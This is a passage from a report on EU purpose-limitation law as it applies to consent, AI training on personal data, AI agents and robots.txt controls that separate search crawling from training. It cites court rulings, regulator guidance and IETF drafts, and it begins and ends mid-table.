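| Safeguards | Restricted access, early deletion, a way to contest the result | Hardly any once the agency has the scores |

The narrow plan probably passes, while the broad one almost certainly fails. The sale of the scores resembles the data trade in the CRIF case. A plan in between, such as scanning the text of all messages but keeping the results in-house, could pass or fail, depending mainly on how well the shop could separate out the sensitive passages.

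The shop would also need a legal ground, most likely its legitimate interest in preventing fraud. In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted network security as an interest of this kind, but told the national court to check whether less intrusive means would work as well. This gives the shop a reason to search order numbers before it searches messages. Support tickets can also easily mix sensitive and ordinary data that the shop cannot separate when it collects them. Under the same judgment, a single sensitive item then brings the whole set under the ban on processing sensitive data, unless an exception applies.

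Article 13(3) requires the shop to tell customers about the new purpose before using the tickets for it. The shop could have avoided the compatibility question by naming fraud prevention as a purpose when it collected the tickets, though it would still have had to meet the other requirements.

### Research and statistics

Under Article 5(1)(b), controllers may presume that further processing for archiving in the public interest, scientific or historical research, or statistics is compatible with the original purpose. The German court's allowance for the census rested on a similar idea, that researchers often can't know in advance what they will want to ask.

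The presumption applies only if the controller follows Article 89(1), which requires safeguards that keep the use of personal data to a minimum. A hospital should use coded records if they can answer its research question, and must use data that no longer identify anyone if those are enough. Under Recital 162, nobody should use statistical results to support decisions about a particular person. A hospital could therefore use old records to estimate how often a treatment fails, but couldn't rely on the presumption to pick out patients for higher insurance premiums.

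The presumption also applies only to compatibility. The Italian data protection authority fined the health data company IQVIA €7 million in September 2026 over a database with the records of about a million patients of 800 general practitioners. IQVIA used it for studies, some for pharmaceutical companies, and argued that the data were anonymous. The authority disagreed because each patient had a persistent identifier that, combined with diagnoses, prescriptions and location data, could single them out. It found that IQVIA had no appropriate legal basis and had not told patients enough, according to Europrivacy's *Norwegian DPA fines Xandr EUR 8 600 000* (2026), a digest of regulators' decisions.

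The limits of "research" are unsettled. In April 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where national regulators agree on common positions, put guidelines on scientific research out for consultation, according to the list of documents in the EDPB's *Consent*.

### One yes for several purposes

Consent lets a controller avoid the compatibility test, so the test would mean little if controllers could collect consent to everything at once. The GDPR therefore requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous.

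Under Article 7(4), anyone judging whether consent was free must take "utmost account" of whether the company made a contract or service conditional on consent to processing that the contract doesn't need. Recital 32 requires consent for each purpose when there are several, and rules out silence and pre-ticked boxes. Under Recital 43, consent is presumed not to be free if people cannot consent separately to different operations where that would be appropriate. Recitals help interpret the articles but aren't binding by themselves, so it mattered whether the courts would rely on them.

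An early test involved Planet49, a German company that ran an online lottery. Its entry page had two checkboxes, according to Norton Rose Fulbright (2019). Users had to tick one to agree to marketing contact from other companies before they could enter. Planet49 had already ticked the other, which allowed cookies that tracked users for advertising, but users could untick it and still enter.

In *Planet49* (2019), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a pre-ticked box was not valid consent to cookies, because a user who does nothing may not have read it. The company running the lottery also could not treat a click on the "take part" button as consent to cookies, since wanting to enter a lottery does not imply accepting tracking. IPPT's *Pre-checked checkbox does not validly constitute consent for the use of cookies* (2019) records a further holding that the site must tell users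 how long the cookies operate and whether third parties can access them.

In *Planet49*, the real example of bundled consent was the checkbox that users had to tick, accepting marketing, to enter a lottery. The German court hadn't asked whether this consent was valid, so the Court of Justice expressly left the question open. Companies learned from the judgment that consent requires an action, but not whether they could make participation conditional on it.

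### A dominant platform

The Court addressed that question in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*. Facebook's terms let Meta collect data about users from its other services and from outside websites and apps, and link it to their Facebook accounts. According to activeMind.legal, the German Federal Cartel Office prohibited Meta in February 2019 from making the processing of this "off-Facebook data" a condition of private use of Facebook in Germany without users' explicit consent. The Office treated the practice as an abuse of Meta's dominant position. Meta appealed, and the German court asked the Court of Justice whether users can freely give consent to a dominant company.

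The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a company's dominance doesn't by itself prevent users from validly consenting to data processing. Dominance is still an important factor, because users with no alternative may be unable to refuse without losing something. Users must be free to refuse particular operations that the contract doesn't need without giving up the service entirely. Meta therefore has to offer them an equivalent alternative without those operations, "if necessary for an appropriate fee".

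The Court also applied Recital 43, holding that it was appropriate to let users consent separately to the use of data from inside and outside Facebook, because they cannot reasonably expect Facebook to process data about what they do elsewhere. If the German judges found no such choice, they had to presume that consent to the use of off-Facebook data was not free. Meta had to prove that consent was valid. As FRA's *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement* (2023) records, the Court also allowed competition authorities to find GDPR breaches when they investigate an abuse of dominance, provided they cooperate with the data protection authorities.

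A news site that has to admit Googlebot is in a very similar position, but it can't use these rules for its articles. The GDPR protects personal data, and most of a publisher's catalogue isn't personal data.

The ban on bundling also applies to smaller companies. OLG München's *Verstoß gegen Koppelungsverbot bei erzwungener Einwilligung in Erhalt von Newslettern bei Online-Shop* (2026), a German appeal judgment from April, went against an online shopping club. New members received an email with one button that both confirmed their account and accepted the newsletter. The club argued that its low prices depended on selling stock quickly, so email advertising was part of the business. The Munich court overturned the lower court's ruling, found a breach of Article 7(4) and ordered the club to stop, with a penalty of up to €250,000 for each further breach.

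However, a company doesn't always need consent to send a newsletter. *Direct marketing e-privacy consent rules clarified in EU court's newsletters ruling* (Newman, 2025) reported that a Romanian publisher could send one without asking for consent to people who had signed up for free access to its articles. The Court of Justice decided that case under the e-Privacy Directive, which has special rules for marketing by email. The Munich club had asked for consent and bundled it. A ban on bundling has no effect where the law doesn't require consent.

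### Combining data across services

The Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law of 2022, regulates the largest platforms more directly. It applies to "gatekeepers", companies that the European Commission designates for particular services. Under Article 5(2), a gatekeeper needs consent before it may do any of the following:

- combine personal data from a designated service with data from its other services or from third parties
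- use personal data from a designated service in another service that it provides separately, or the reverse
- sign users in to its other services in order to combine their data
- process, for advertising, the data of people who use other companies' services that run on its platform

It must give the user a specific choice, and if the user refuses, it can't ask again for the same purpose within a year.

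Under the GDPR, a court has to decide whether consent was freely given in the circumstances. Article 5(2) of the Digital Markets Act instead bans practices such as combining personal data across a gatekeeper's services, with consent as the main exception. As with the ban on self-referral, an auditor doesn't need evidence of motive and can look for a join between two databases.

In October 2025 the Commission and the EDPB published draft guidelines on how the Digital Markets Act and the GDPR fit together. According to Digital Watch's *Public consultation*, gatekeepers would need separate consent to combine data across services, including for AI training, and couldn't rely on legitimate interests or a contract instead. The EDPB's members endorsed the text unanimously and agreed to an eight-week public consultation (EDPB, 2025).

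Services are designated individually, so the protection also applies service by service. In June 2026 the EU's General Court annulled Meta's designation for Marketplace, its classified advertising service, but upheld its designation for Messenger, according to Cyprus News Agency's *ΔΕΕ*.

### Consent or pay

The phrase about an appropriate fee in the Meta judgment had large consequences because companies can use it to defend "consent or pay" models. Under these models, users either accept tracking for advertising or pay for a version without it, so a company can argue that they are able to refuse. Whether their consent is freely given depends on how high the price is and what other options they have.

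In Opinion 08/2024, from April 2024, the EDPB was sceptical of large platforms offering only those two options. Nordot reported that it wanted them to give "significant consideration" to also offering a free version without behavioural advertising, for example one with advertising that uses less or no personal data. PPC Land's *EU Data Watchdog* lists other concerns, including fees high enough to push people into consenting and all-or-nothing choices where the platform should have offered specific ones.

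The Austrian newspaper *Der Standard* offered readers a similar choice. In August 2025, Austria's Federal Administrative Court upheld a regulator's decision against the newspaper. According to 2B Advice's *Ruling on "Pay or Okay" models* (2025), part of the problem was that readers could not choose purpose by purpose. The option to pay did not fix this, because a reader who didn't mind audience statistics but objected to advertising profiles still had to accept both or pay. The court permitted an appeal against its ruling.

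noyb argues that 99.9% of users consent under such models, although only 1 to 7% want tracking when someone asks them, as Newswav's *Austrian newspaper’s pay or consent model violates EU privacy rules* reported. These are a campaigner's figures, and people often accept things they dislike in order to save money, but the gap is wide. The same article mentions that in April 2025 the Commission fined Meta €200 million under the DMA over its own version of the model.

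A case about the word "free" may affect how courts see this arrangement. German consumer groups challenged Facebook's 2015 slogan that it "is and remains free". The Court of Justice of the European Union summarised Advocate General Laila Medina's opinion of 19 November 2026 in *A social network is not free when you pay with your data* (2026). Medina, who advises the Court, proposed that giving personal data for commercial use is a form of payment, so a company cannot call such a service free. A company could still do so if it used the data only to provide the service or to comply with legal duties, so whether a service has a price would depend on what the data is used for. The opinion doesn't bind the judges, and it concerns advertising claims, not the validity of consent. But if users already pay with their data, it is harder to describe the fee as a charge for something that others get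 for nothing.

### How much force the rule has

These rules may do little to constrain a determined company, and purpose limitation may mostly produce longer privacy notices. The controller writes its own purposes and, with good lawyers, can list many of them. It also applies the compatibility test itself, usually without needing anyone's approval. If it worries that consent would not hold up, it can rely on legitimate interests, which do not require the person's agreement.

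Defenders of the rule can cite the Meta judgment in response, because Meta tried most of these routes. Meta argued that personalised content was part of its contract with users. The Court replied that processing must be "objectively indispensable" to the contract, and that personalisation appeared useful but not necessary, since Meta could offer the network without it. On legitimate interests, the Court held that even users of a free network can't reasonably expect their data to be used for personalised advertising without their consent, so their interests override Meta's. It accepted "product improvement" as a possible interest but doubted that it could justify processing on this scale. It also held that sharing data with the police can't, in principle, be a legitimate interest of Meta's, because it is unrelated to Meta's business. A broad purpose may satisfy the first half of Article 5(1)(b),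 but it makes necessity harder to prove.

Purpose limitation also has a justification that doesn't depend on winning in court. PANELFIT's *Purpose limitation* explains the rule as a limit on the power a controller gains by holding people's data. Even a generous list of purposes excludes some uses, and it gives regulators a text to compare with the controller's conduct.

The defence works well in cases that reach a judge, but few reach one quickly. The Court of Justice ruled on Facebook's terms more than four years after the Cartel Office's decision. noyb complained about the trade in address data in March 2021, and the Austrian Supreme Court's rulings came more than five years later, in other people's cases. The companies could keep using the data in the meantime. The rule therefore seems much more effective against large, visible practices that somebody is willing to litigate than against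 function creep that no outsider notices.

The Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025. Osborne Clarke's *General Data Protection Regulation and Digital Omnibus* (2025) shows the proposed changes article by article. In February 2026 the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor supported the aim of simplification but raised key concerns.

### Duties on paper and conduct in practice

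Statutes and judgments establish a controller's legal duties but are much weaker evidence of its actual practice. For example, noyb reports that CRIF and the address publisher AZ Direct refused to comply with earlier decisions against them on purpose limitation, although both the regulator and the Federal Administrative Court had sided with noyb.

Companies can also wrongly rely on consent collected by another company. Norway's data protection authority fined the advertising company Xandr €8.6 million in October 2026 for processing data about users of Grindr, a dating app for gay, bi, trans and queer people. Xandr had relied on the consent that Grindr collected, which was invalid. According to Europrivacy, the authority held that each company sharing responsibility must check for itself that consent is valid and covers its own processing. But an advertising auction passes data to many companies,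 and a user has no practical way to find out which of them checked.

In other cases the company accepts the duty, but its systems fail to carry it out. A BBVA customer in Italy refused marketing through the bank's app, then again through customer service. The bank recorded the choice correctly, but a fault kept it from reaching the system that sent the advertisements. The customer received at least ten over seven months, and the Italian authority fined BBVA about €5.5 million. The customer could tell something was wrong because the notifications kept appearing on a phone. If the same fault had let the bank use the data for an internal credit model, the customer would probably never have known to complain.

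## Rulings and official guidance: personal data reused for AI, and agents with open-ended purposes

The GDPR requires a developer to specify a purpose for personal data by the time of collection. A bank building a credit model can name the model's use in advance, but the developer of a general-purpose model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, doesn't know most of the model's thousands of uses when gathering the training data. For example, training on a complaint to an online shop might help the model draft apologies, translate letters or write a comedy sketch.

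The GDPR binds developers. Data protection authorities have published guidance on how they intend to apply it to AI, though a court could disagree with them. The EU is also negotiating amendments that would make AI training easier to justify.

### Naming a purpose for a model with many uses

The French data protection authority, the CNIL, has given the most concrete guidance on how to word such a purpose. In *AI system development* (2026), it says that the requirement to define a purpose has to be adapted to AI but still applies, in response to some developers' objection that no purpose can fit a model that may develop unplanned abilities.

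If the developer knows how people will use the system, that use can serve as the purpose of the training too. The CNIL gives the example of an organisation that photographs trains with passengers on board to train an algorithm that measures crowding. For a general-purpose model, the developer must instead name both the type of system and the capabilities it can reasonably foresee. These are some of the authority's examples:

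| Stated purpose | Specific enough? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A large language model that can answer questions, write, translate, summarise and classify text | Yes | Names the type and the capabilities |
| A voice recognition model that can identify a speaker's language, age and gender | Yes | Names the type and the capabilities |
| A generative AI model | No | Names no capabilities |
| A model to identify a person's age | No | Doesn't name the type, so it could use photographs, voices or something else |
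| Development and improvement of an AI system | No | Names neither |

This rules out the vaguest descriptions, but a capability is not quite a purpose. "Summarising text" covers both a doctor condensing a patient's history and an insurer looking for reasons to reject that patient's claim. The language model description that the CNIL accepts ends in "etc.", and a developer could probably rely on a similar one for years.

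The CNIL recommends adding the riskiest foreseeable capabilities, the functions that the design excludes and the conditions of use. These additions would restrict developers more, but they are good practice, not a requirement. Developers should also remind the organisations that use their models to define their own purposes as precisely as possible. Much of purpose limitation therefore happens at deployment instead of training. That makes some sense, since the harm usually depends on the use, but by then the person whose complaint went into the training data has little say over any particular use.

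A developer that has named a purpose for the training still needs to check whether it may use data it already has. If the shop collected complaints to answer customers and never mentioned AI, the CNIL expects it to apply the compatibility test before training on the complaints, unless the customers consent or a law authorises the reuse. A company that sells such data for training must check that the sale is compatible with the original purpose.

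Developers who download a public dataset have a lighter duty. They should check that its description gives its source, that it doesn't obviously come from a crime or from something an authority has prohibited, and that its lawfulness isn't in glaring doubt. They should also examine any sensitive data more closely. They don't have to verify that whoever compiled the dataset met every obligation. This is practical, because a small developer can hardly investigate millions of web pages, but it makes data easier to reuse once somebody else has published them.

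### Legitimate interest

Developers who scrape the web can't realistically ask everyone for consent, so most companies rely on legitimate interests. In September 2024 the Irish data protection authority asked the EDPB when they may do so. The EDPB answered with *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which national authorities must take into account when they investigate. The opinion expressly leaves out the compatibility test, noting only that Article 6(4) may be relevant and that national authorities should assess whether it applies. It therefore gives much more guidance on whether a developer has a legal ground than on whether existing data may be used for a new purpose.

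A developer relying on legitimate interests has to pass three steps:

1. **Interest.** It must be lawful, clearly worded and real. Developing a conversational assistant can qualify, and so can detecting fraud.
2. **Necessity.** There must be no less intrusive way to achieve the same result. If a model trained without personal data would do, the developer may not use personal data.
3. **Balance.** The interests and rights of the people in the data must not outweigh the developer's interest.

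The result often depends on what people could reasonably expect. The EDPB lists factors such as whether the data were public, whether people had any relationship with the developer, what privacy settings the source offered, and whether people knew their data were online. A sentence about AI in a privacy policy isn't enough by itself to show that people could reasonably expect their data to be used for training.

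A developer can add safeguards beyond those the GDPR requires if the balance seems to go against it. It could replace names and email addresses with invented ones, or delay using the data after collection to give people time to object. It could also offer an unconditional opt-out. The right to object under Article 21 is narrower, because people have to give reasons relating to their own situation and the developer can override the objection on compelling grounds.

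Robots.txt also matters in this assessment. The EDPB suggests that developers could exclude sites that clearly object to scraping for AI, for instance by respecting robots.txt. The CNIL is stricter and tells developers not to collect data from sites that oppose scraping through such files. This guidance gives the file some legal weight that the technical standard does not, at least where the pages contain personal data. But it helps only if a site can express its objection. A news site that admits Googlebot for search hasn't opposed crawling by that bot, so an authority would need some other sign, such as an entry for Google-Extended, to know that the site objects to training.

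### When the training was unlawful

A model can outlast the dataset it was trained on, so it matters whether unlawful training affects the lawfulness of later use. The EDPB first asks whether the model still contains personal data. Training can leave information about people in the model's parameters even if the developer never intended the model to reveal it. The EDPB says authorities should treat a model as anonymous only if the chance of obtaining such data, through extraction or ordinary queries, is insignificant. They shouldn't accept a claim of anonymity without evidence, and resistance to currently known attacks doesn't prove that a model is anonymous.

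If personal data remain in the model and the same company deploys it, the authority has to decide case by case how far the original breach affects the deployment. If the company relies on legitimate interests for the deployment, the authority takes the breach into account when balancing those interests against people's rights.

If a different company deploys the model, it should first make an appropriate check that the developer didn't train it unlawfully. The EDPB expects a more thorough check where the risks are greater, so a hospital that buys a diagnostic model should presumably check more carefully than a bakery that uses a chatbot to write its menu. A company can hardly claim it didn't know about unlawful training if a court or regulator has already ruled against the developer.

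If the model is truly anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to its operation, and the earlier breach should not affect the lawfulness of later use. This follows from the GDPR covering only personal data, but it leaves a significant gap in purpose binding. A developer could unlawfully train a model on data that people gave for another purpose and still keep a lawful product, as long as nobody can extract the data from the model.

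The main protection against this is that authorities can still act against the training itself. They may fine the developer or order it to erase part of the dataset or, if that isn't possible, the whole dataset or even the model, as long as the measure is proportionate. The guidance only describes these powers, so the protection depends on a regulator being willing to use them on a product with millions of users.

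### Meta's public posts

The Cologne Higher Regional Court applied these ideas in an urgent case in May 2025. Meta had announced in April that it would soon train its AI models on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram in the EU, and the consumer advice centre of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the court for an injunction. The court refused on 23 May, a few days before the training was due to start.

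The court accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest in developing AI and that less intrusive means would not have worked equally well. In balancing the interests, it gave weight to the posts already being public and findable through search engines. Meta had also told users about the plan, and they could prevent the use of their posts by objecting or making the posts private. The training data would not contain direct identifiers such as full names and email addresses.

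Two parts of the reasoning are more contentious. The first is the treatment of sensitive data. Public posts inevitably mention illnesses, religion and politics, often other people's. The court read the ban on processing such data narrowly, drawing on case law under which a search engine operator's duty arises when the person concerned asks for a removal. Yet in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* the Court of Justice had held that one sensitive item can bring a whole dataset under the ban if the data cannot be separated, and the EDPB repeated that rule in its opinion on AI models. The analogy with search engines also seems weak, because a search engine can remove a link when someone complains, whereas removing a post's influence from a trained model is much harder.

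The Cologne court's reading of the Digital Markets Act is also contentious. The Act forbids Meta to combine personal data across its services without consent. The court found no combination, because Meta would put posts from Facebook and Instagram into one training set without linking the posts of any particular user. That reading fits a rule meant to limit profiling. But if the final guidelines on the Digital Markets Act and the GDPR keep the draft's consent requirement for AI training, it will be hard to defend.

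noyb had objected before the ruling that Meta could not rely on legitimate interests for AI training when the Court of Justice had already refused to let it do so for personalised advertising. The two uses do differ. Advertising profiles follow identified people and affect what each of them sees, while a language model mostly learns patterns from posts by very many people. On the other hand, people who posted holiday pictures in 2012 had more reason to expect advertising than to expect a language model. For old posts, the court's reasoning relies heavily on an opt-out that somebody who has abandoned an account, or who appears in a friend's post, is unlikely to use.

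The decision is a provisional assessment from urgent proceedings and doesn't bind courts elsewhere. In August 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Schleswig-Holstein rejected a similar application by SOMI, a Dutch foundation, for lack of urgency, without resolving the main dispute.

### The Digital Omnibus

The Commission's proposals of November 2025, called the Digital Omnibus, would address part of this dispute through legislation. One part of the package amends the EU's AI Act. Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), and it took effect in July. The other part, which would amend the GDPR, is still under negotiation.

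For AI, the Commission proposed a new Article 88c. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), it would state that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI systems, except where other laws require consent. In February 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, saw no need for the article because companies can already use this ground in some cases (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). They welcomed a limited exception for sensitive data that end up in training sets incidentally, but wanted its scope clarified.

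The member states, which negotiate in the Council, changed their position more than once. In April 2026 they opposed the new article, as Agence Europe reported in *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reports that a compromise text of 21 May also left it out. The law firm Noerr criticised the Council for moving the idea into a recital, which it thought would leave more legal uncertainty than an article. But on 21 October the Council agreed a position that brought the article back as Article 88bis, as it announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026).

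Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, describes the Council's text, which differs from the Commission's proposal in several ways:

| Issue | Commission, November 2025 | Council, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal ground for AI | Legitimate interests, in Article 88c | Legitimate interests, in Article 88bis, with safeguards and the right to object on any legal ground |
| Sensitive data in training sets | Exception for incidental and leftover data | Similar exception. Companies must delete what they find or, if they can't, keep it out of outputs and away from third parties |
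| Pseudonymised data | Not personal for a company that can't identify the people, through a new definition of personal data | Definition unchanged, but a new Article 25a has a similar effect for third parties |

People disagree about whether Article 88bis would only accept AI development as a legitimate interest or also presume that this interest outweighs everyone else's. noyb's *AI* (2026) calls the article "digital expropriation" and argues that AI companies' interests would automatically prevail, even over those of people who were never their customers. It adds that the safeguards the Council mentions already apply under existing law. Cornelißen reads the article as keeping the balancing test, because that test is part of the legal ground it refers to, and therefore as mainly confirming current practice. This reading seems closer to how the GDPR is built, but companies would surely cite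 the article as a sign that lawmakers wanted the balance to favour them.

Even a generous legal ground would leave open whether training is compatible with the purpose for which a company collected its data. On that question, the Commission's more important proposal was to treat further processing for scientific research as compatible without the Article 6(4) test, and to define research so that it can include work with a commercial aim. The EDPB and EDPS supported a common definition, but a broad one could let a company describe training its next product as research. Under the CNIL's current guidance, a private company generally has to show that its work is new, creative, uncertain in outcome, systematic and reproducible, which would exclude much routine product development.

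The rule on pseudonymised data could matter as much. If a developer buys support tickets with codes in place of names and can't identify anyone, the tickets would not be personal data for that developer, and purpose limitation would not apply to it. The shop that sold them would still need a lawful and compatible reason for the sale, so enforcement would depend almost entirely on the seller.

Nothing in this part of the package is law yet. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Rudl (2026) expected Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, after which it will negotiate with the Council and the Commission. Members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and online privacy rules, according to noyb's *Ranking* (2026). In October, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Stroebele Romero, 2026) described the camps in Parliament as far apart. On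 19 November, a coalition of campaign groups was still urging lawmakers to protect existing rights (LDH, *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*, 2026).

### Agents with open-ended purposes

A vague purpose can affect what an AI agent does with personal data within seconds. UK law has a purpose limitation rule much like the EU's, and in January 2026 the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published a report on agentic AI. It listed risks including that organisations would set purposes too broadly to allow for open-ended tasks and general-purpose agents, and that agents would process more personal information than their instructions required. The report sets out the ICO's early thinking and isn't formal guidance, but it makes clear that organisations remain responsible for what their agents do with personal data.

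EU bodies have addressed agents mostly through their work on language models. In April 2025 the EDPB published an expert report on privacy risks in these models, with a travel and calendar assistant as a worked example. The EDPB's Opinion 28/2024 mentions agents only in passing, as a possible means of manipulation, but its discussion of improving deployed models is more useful here. It distinguishes between using someone's input to adapt the service to that person and using it to change the service for all customers. For example, a user probably expects an assistant to remember which supplier sends their invoices, but may not expect the company to train its next model on those invoices.

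Suppose the company behind the mailbox assistant states its purpose as "helping you with your email". That describes the product accurately, but it is broad enough to cover reading every message in the account. The company could state a general purpose for the service and limit each task to the narrower purpose in the user's request. It is in a better position than the developer of a general-purpose model because it doesn't have to predict each use when the user signs up.

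One can object that the ICO's concern with wording is misplaced, because the fault lies in the permissions developers grant. An assistant with full access can open the medical letters however precisely its purpose is worded. If its token covers only the supplier's messages, even a vague purpose does little damage. Engineers can also narrow a token before lawyers agree on what "helping" means.

The objection is largely right about access, and existing law already covers the developer's choices about it. Article 25(2) of the GDPR requires controllers to ensure that, by default, they process only the personal data necessary for each specific purpose, and this includes how accessible the data are. A regulator could use it against a company that requests access to a whole mailbox to find one invoice. But what is necessary depends on the purpose. If the company may define its purpose as managing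 all of the user's email, access to all of it looks necessary and may be lawful, because the regulator has no narrower purpose to judge the permission against.

However narrow the token is, whether the company may keep the invoice, train on it or use it to recommend a loan still depends on the stated purpose. The mailbox owner can't settle every question by agreeing to everything, because the messages contain other people's data. If the owner's sister wrote about her illness, she was sharing that information with a relative, and the owner's consent to the assistant does not count as her consent.

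## Measurements of the web: crawler controls by purpose and whether crawlers obey them

European regulators treat a robots.txt file as a sign of whether a site objects to scraping for AI, so it matters how precisely a site can state its objection and whether crawlers obey it. Outsiders can measure some of this because the files are public and web servers usually log the requests they receive.

### Separate crawlers and control tokens

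OpenAI lets sites choose between purposes by running separate crawlers. GPTBot collects pages for training and OAI-SearchBot collects them for search in ChatGPT, according to AI観測ラボ's *robots.txtで「AI学習に使わないで」と伝えられる？* (2026), a Japanese guide to these controls. A third program, ChatGPT-User, opens a page when ChatGPT needs it to answer a user's question. Anthropic divides the same three tasks among ClaudeBot, Claude-SearchBot and Claude-User.

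Google instead uses a control token, Google-Extended, which sites can list in robots.txt although no crawler goes by that name. According to Google's documentation, the token has no identification string of its own, and Google's existing crawlers do the fetching. Similarly, Apple's Applebot fetches pages, and Applebot-Extended controls whether Apple may train its models on them.

With a control token, a site doesn't have to serve the same page to several crawlers, but violations are much harder to notice. If a site refuses GPTBot and its log shows GPTBot fetching an article, either OpenAI has broken the rule or somebody is impersonating its crawler. The site can usually tell which, because OpenAI publishes the network addresses its crawlers use. If the site refuses Google-Extended, Googlebot still fetches the same pages, so the log looks the same whether or not Google complies.

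Even with separate crawlers, the log wouldn't show whether OpenAI had trained a model on pages that OAI-SearchBot collected.

### A file that allows search and refuses training

A news site that wants to appear in search but not in training data could write this:

```
User-agent: Googlebot
Allow: /

User-agent: Google-Extended
Disallow: /

User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
Allow: /

User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
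```

In each rule, "/" stands for the whole site. Google acts on the first two groups and OpenAI on the last two.

| Name | Rule | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Googlebot | Allow | Google may fetch every page for its search results, and also for the AI features inside search |
| Google-Extended | Disallow | Googlebot still fetches every page, but Google should not use the copies to train Gemini models or to ground answers in the Gemini assistant |
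| OAI-SearchBot | Allow | OpenAI may fetch every page for search in ChatGPT |
| GPTBot | Disallow | OpenAI's training crawler should not fetch any page |

The two "Allow" groups change nothing by themselves, because a crawler may fetch any page that no rule forbids. They matter if the file also has a general group, "User-agent: *", that blocks all other crawlers, because a crawler follows the group with its own name and ignores the general one. The file doesn't mention ChatGPT-User, so that program may open any page.

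Allowing a search crawler in the file also permits different uses at the two companies. Google shows ordinary links as well as generated answers, while ChatGPT's search mainly writes an answer and cites its sources. A publisher that admits OAI-SearchBot therefore lets OpenAI ground answers in its pages, and it can't use the file to ask for links alone.

### What Google-Extended covers

Rijo explains that Google-Extended governs training and grounding for both the Gemini assistant and Vertex AI, the service through which Google sells its models to developers. A site can apply the rule to only some paths, so a publisher could offer Gemini its old articles and withhold current reporting. Google may cache robots.txt for up to 24 hours, so a change may not take effect for a day.

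The token does not cover AI Overviews or AI Mode, the conversational version of Google's search. Among Google's older controls, a "nosnippet" tag limits what these features can show but also removes the extract under an ordinary search link, and "noindex" removes the page from search altogether. The newer setting for site owners avoids these effects on ordinary search, but PPC Land describes it as operating at the product level, so it does not appear in the site's log either.

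Disallowing Google-Extended doesn't undo past training. Google similarly told the UK's competition regulator that it could not feasibly remove content already added to its search AI models.

Google also controls what the token means. When it announced Google-Extended in September 2023, it said sites could choose whether to "help improve" its AI products. An older version of its documentation mentioned grounding only for Vertex AI. In April 2025, Google rewrote the text to name training explicitly and to define grounding as a second use, including in the Gemini assistant. Search Engine Journal's *Google Updates Gemini/Vertex AI User Agent Documentation* reported that Google presented this as a clarification, and Google's systems may have worked that way already. But a publisher that had listed the token in 2023 to stay out of training could find that the same two lines now officially kept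 it out of Gemini's cited answers too.

### A vocabulary of uses

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, has been working on common definitions for nearly two years through a group called AI Preferences (AIPREF). One of the group's two main drafts defines the uses, and the other defines how to attach a preference to a page.

In the September 2026 version of the first draft, Keller and Thomson (2026), in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, propose three categories:

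| Category | Definition | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| AI Training | Using content to modify the learned parameters of a generative AI model | Leaves out models that perform only non-generative tasks, such as classification |
| AI Use | Using content as input to a generative model, unless the user supplied it directly | Leaves out anything that counts as training |
| Search | Using content in an application whose main purpose is to select items and direct users to them | Requires a link to the original, and leaves out generated summaries |

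AI Overviews fall outside this definition of search because they summarise. A publisher could therefore allow search and refuse AI use, which it can't do by admitting or refusing Googlebot. The search category also permits any internal processing, including training AI models, as long as the results serve only the search application. A site that refused training but allowed search would still be letting Google train a model that ranks links.

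The second draft is Illyes and Thomson (2025), in *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP*. It adds the field that robots.txt lacks, a line for the use of a page:

```
User-agent: *
Allow: /
Content-Usage: train-ai=n, search=y
```

The "Allow" line controls fetching, and the "Content-Usage" line states a preference for how the content is used afterwards. A server can also send the preference with each page. The preference in force when the crawler fetches a page applies to that copy. If the site owner changes it later, the new preference applies only to copies fetched after the change.

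The group has had the most trouble with AI systems using content to answer questions. The IETF's July 2025 draft had a category for this use, but the September 2025 draft dropped it, and Keller and Thomson's August 2026 version covered only training and search. The category returned as AI Use in the September 2026 draft. Between its removal and return, members of the group debated whether to define categories by what goes into a system or by what comes out, as Open Future's *IETF AI Preferences vocabulary* (2025) records. Any definition has to distinguish a search engine that summarises an article for millions of people from a reader who asks an assistant to explain one page. The September 2026 draft tries to do this by exempting content that the user supplies directly, but its editors have not settled whether pasting a link counts as supplying the content.

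The group has not reached formal consensus on any of the definitions, although the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* page gave August 2026 as the target for both drafts. Even a finished standard would not bind anyone. Keller and Thomson state that preferences "are not a security mechanism" and that recipients choose whether to follow them.

The group won't discuss whether a dominant search engine should have to offer such choices. Its chairs announced on 25 November that they would treat sustained antitrust arguments as disruptive (Nottingham, 2026, *Handling antitrust / competition law concerns*). Companies that want Google to run a separate AI crawler, as Cloudflare does in *Google’s AI advantage*, have to take the matter to regulators.

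### The shared training signal

A simpler proposal appeared on 30 October 2026. Kelley, in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, suggested that a site write an ordinary group of rules, but put the name of a use where the name of a crawler would normally go:

```
User-agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

This group refuses training on everything except the press kit. Its main advantage is that crawlers can already read the format. Sasson (2026), in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*, reports that Google's software ignores any line in robots.txt that it doesn't recognise, so a "Content-Usage" line would do nothing there until Google changed its software. Sasson also points out that even a site that already refuses all crawlers under "User-agent: *" has to add the new group, because "*" never matches the new token.

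Kelley works at Anthropic, and three other companies announced support on the same day. Their plans differ, as Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reported:

| Company | Start | Effect when a site refuses training |
|---|---|---|
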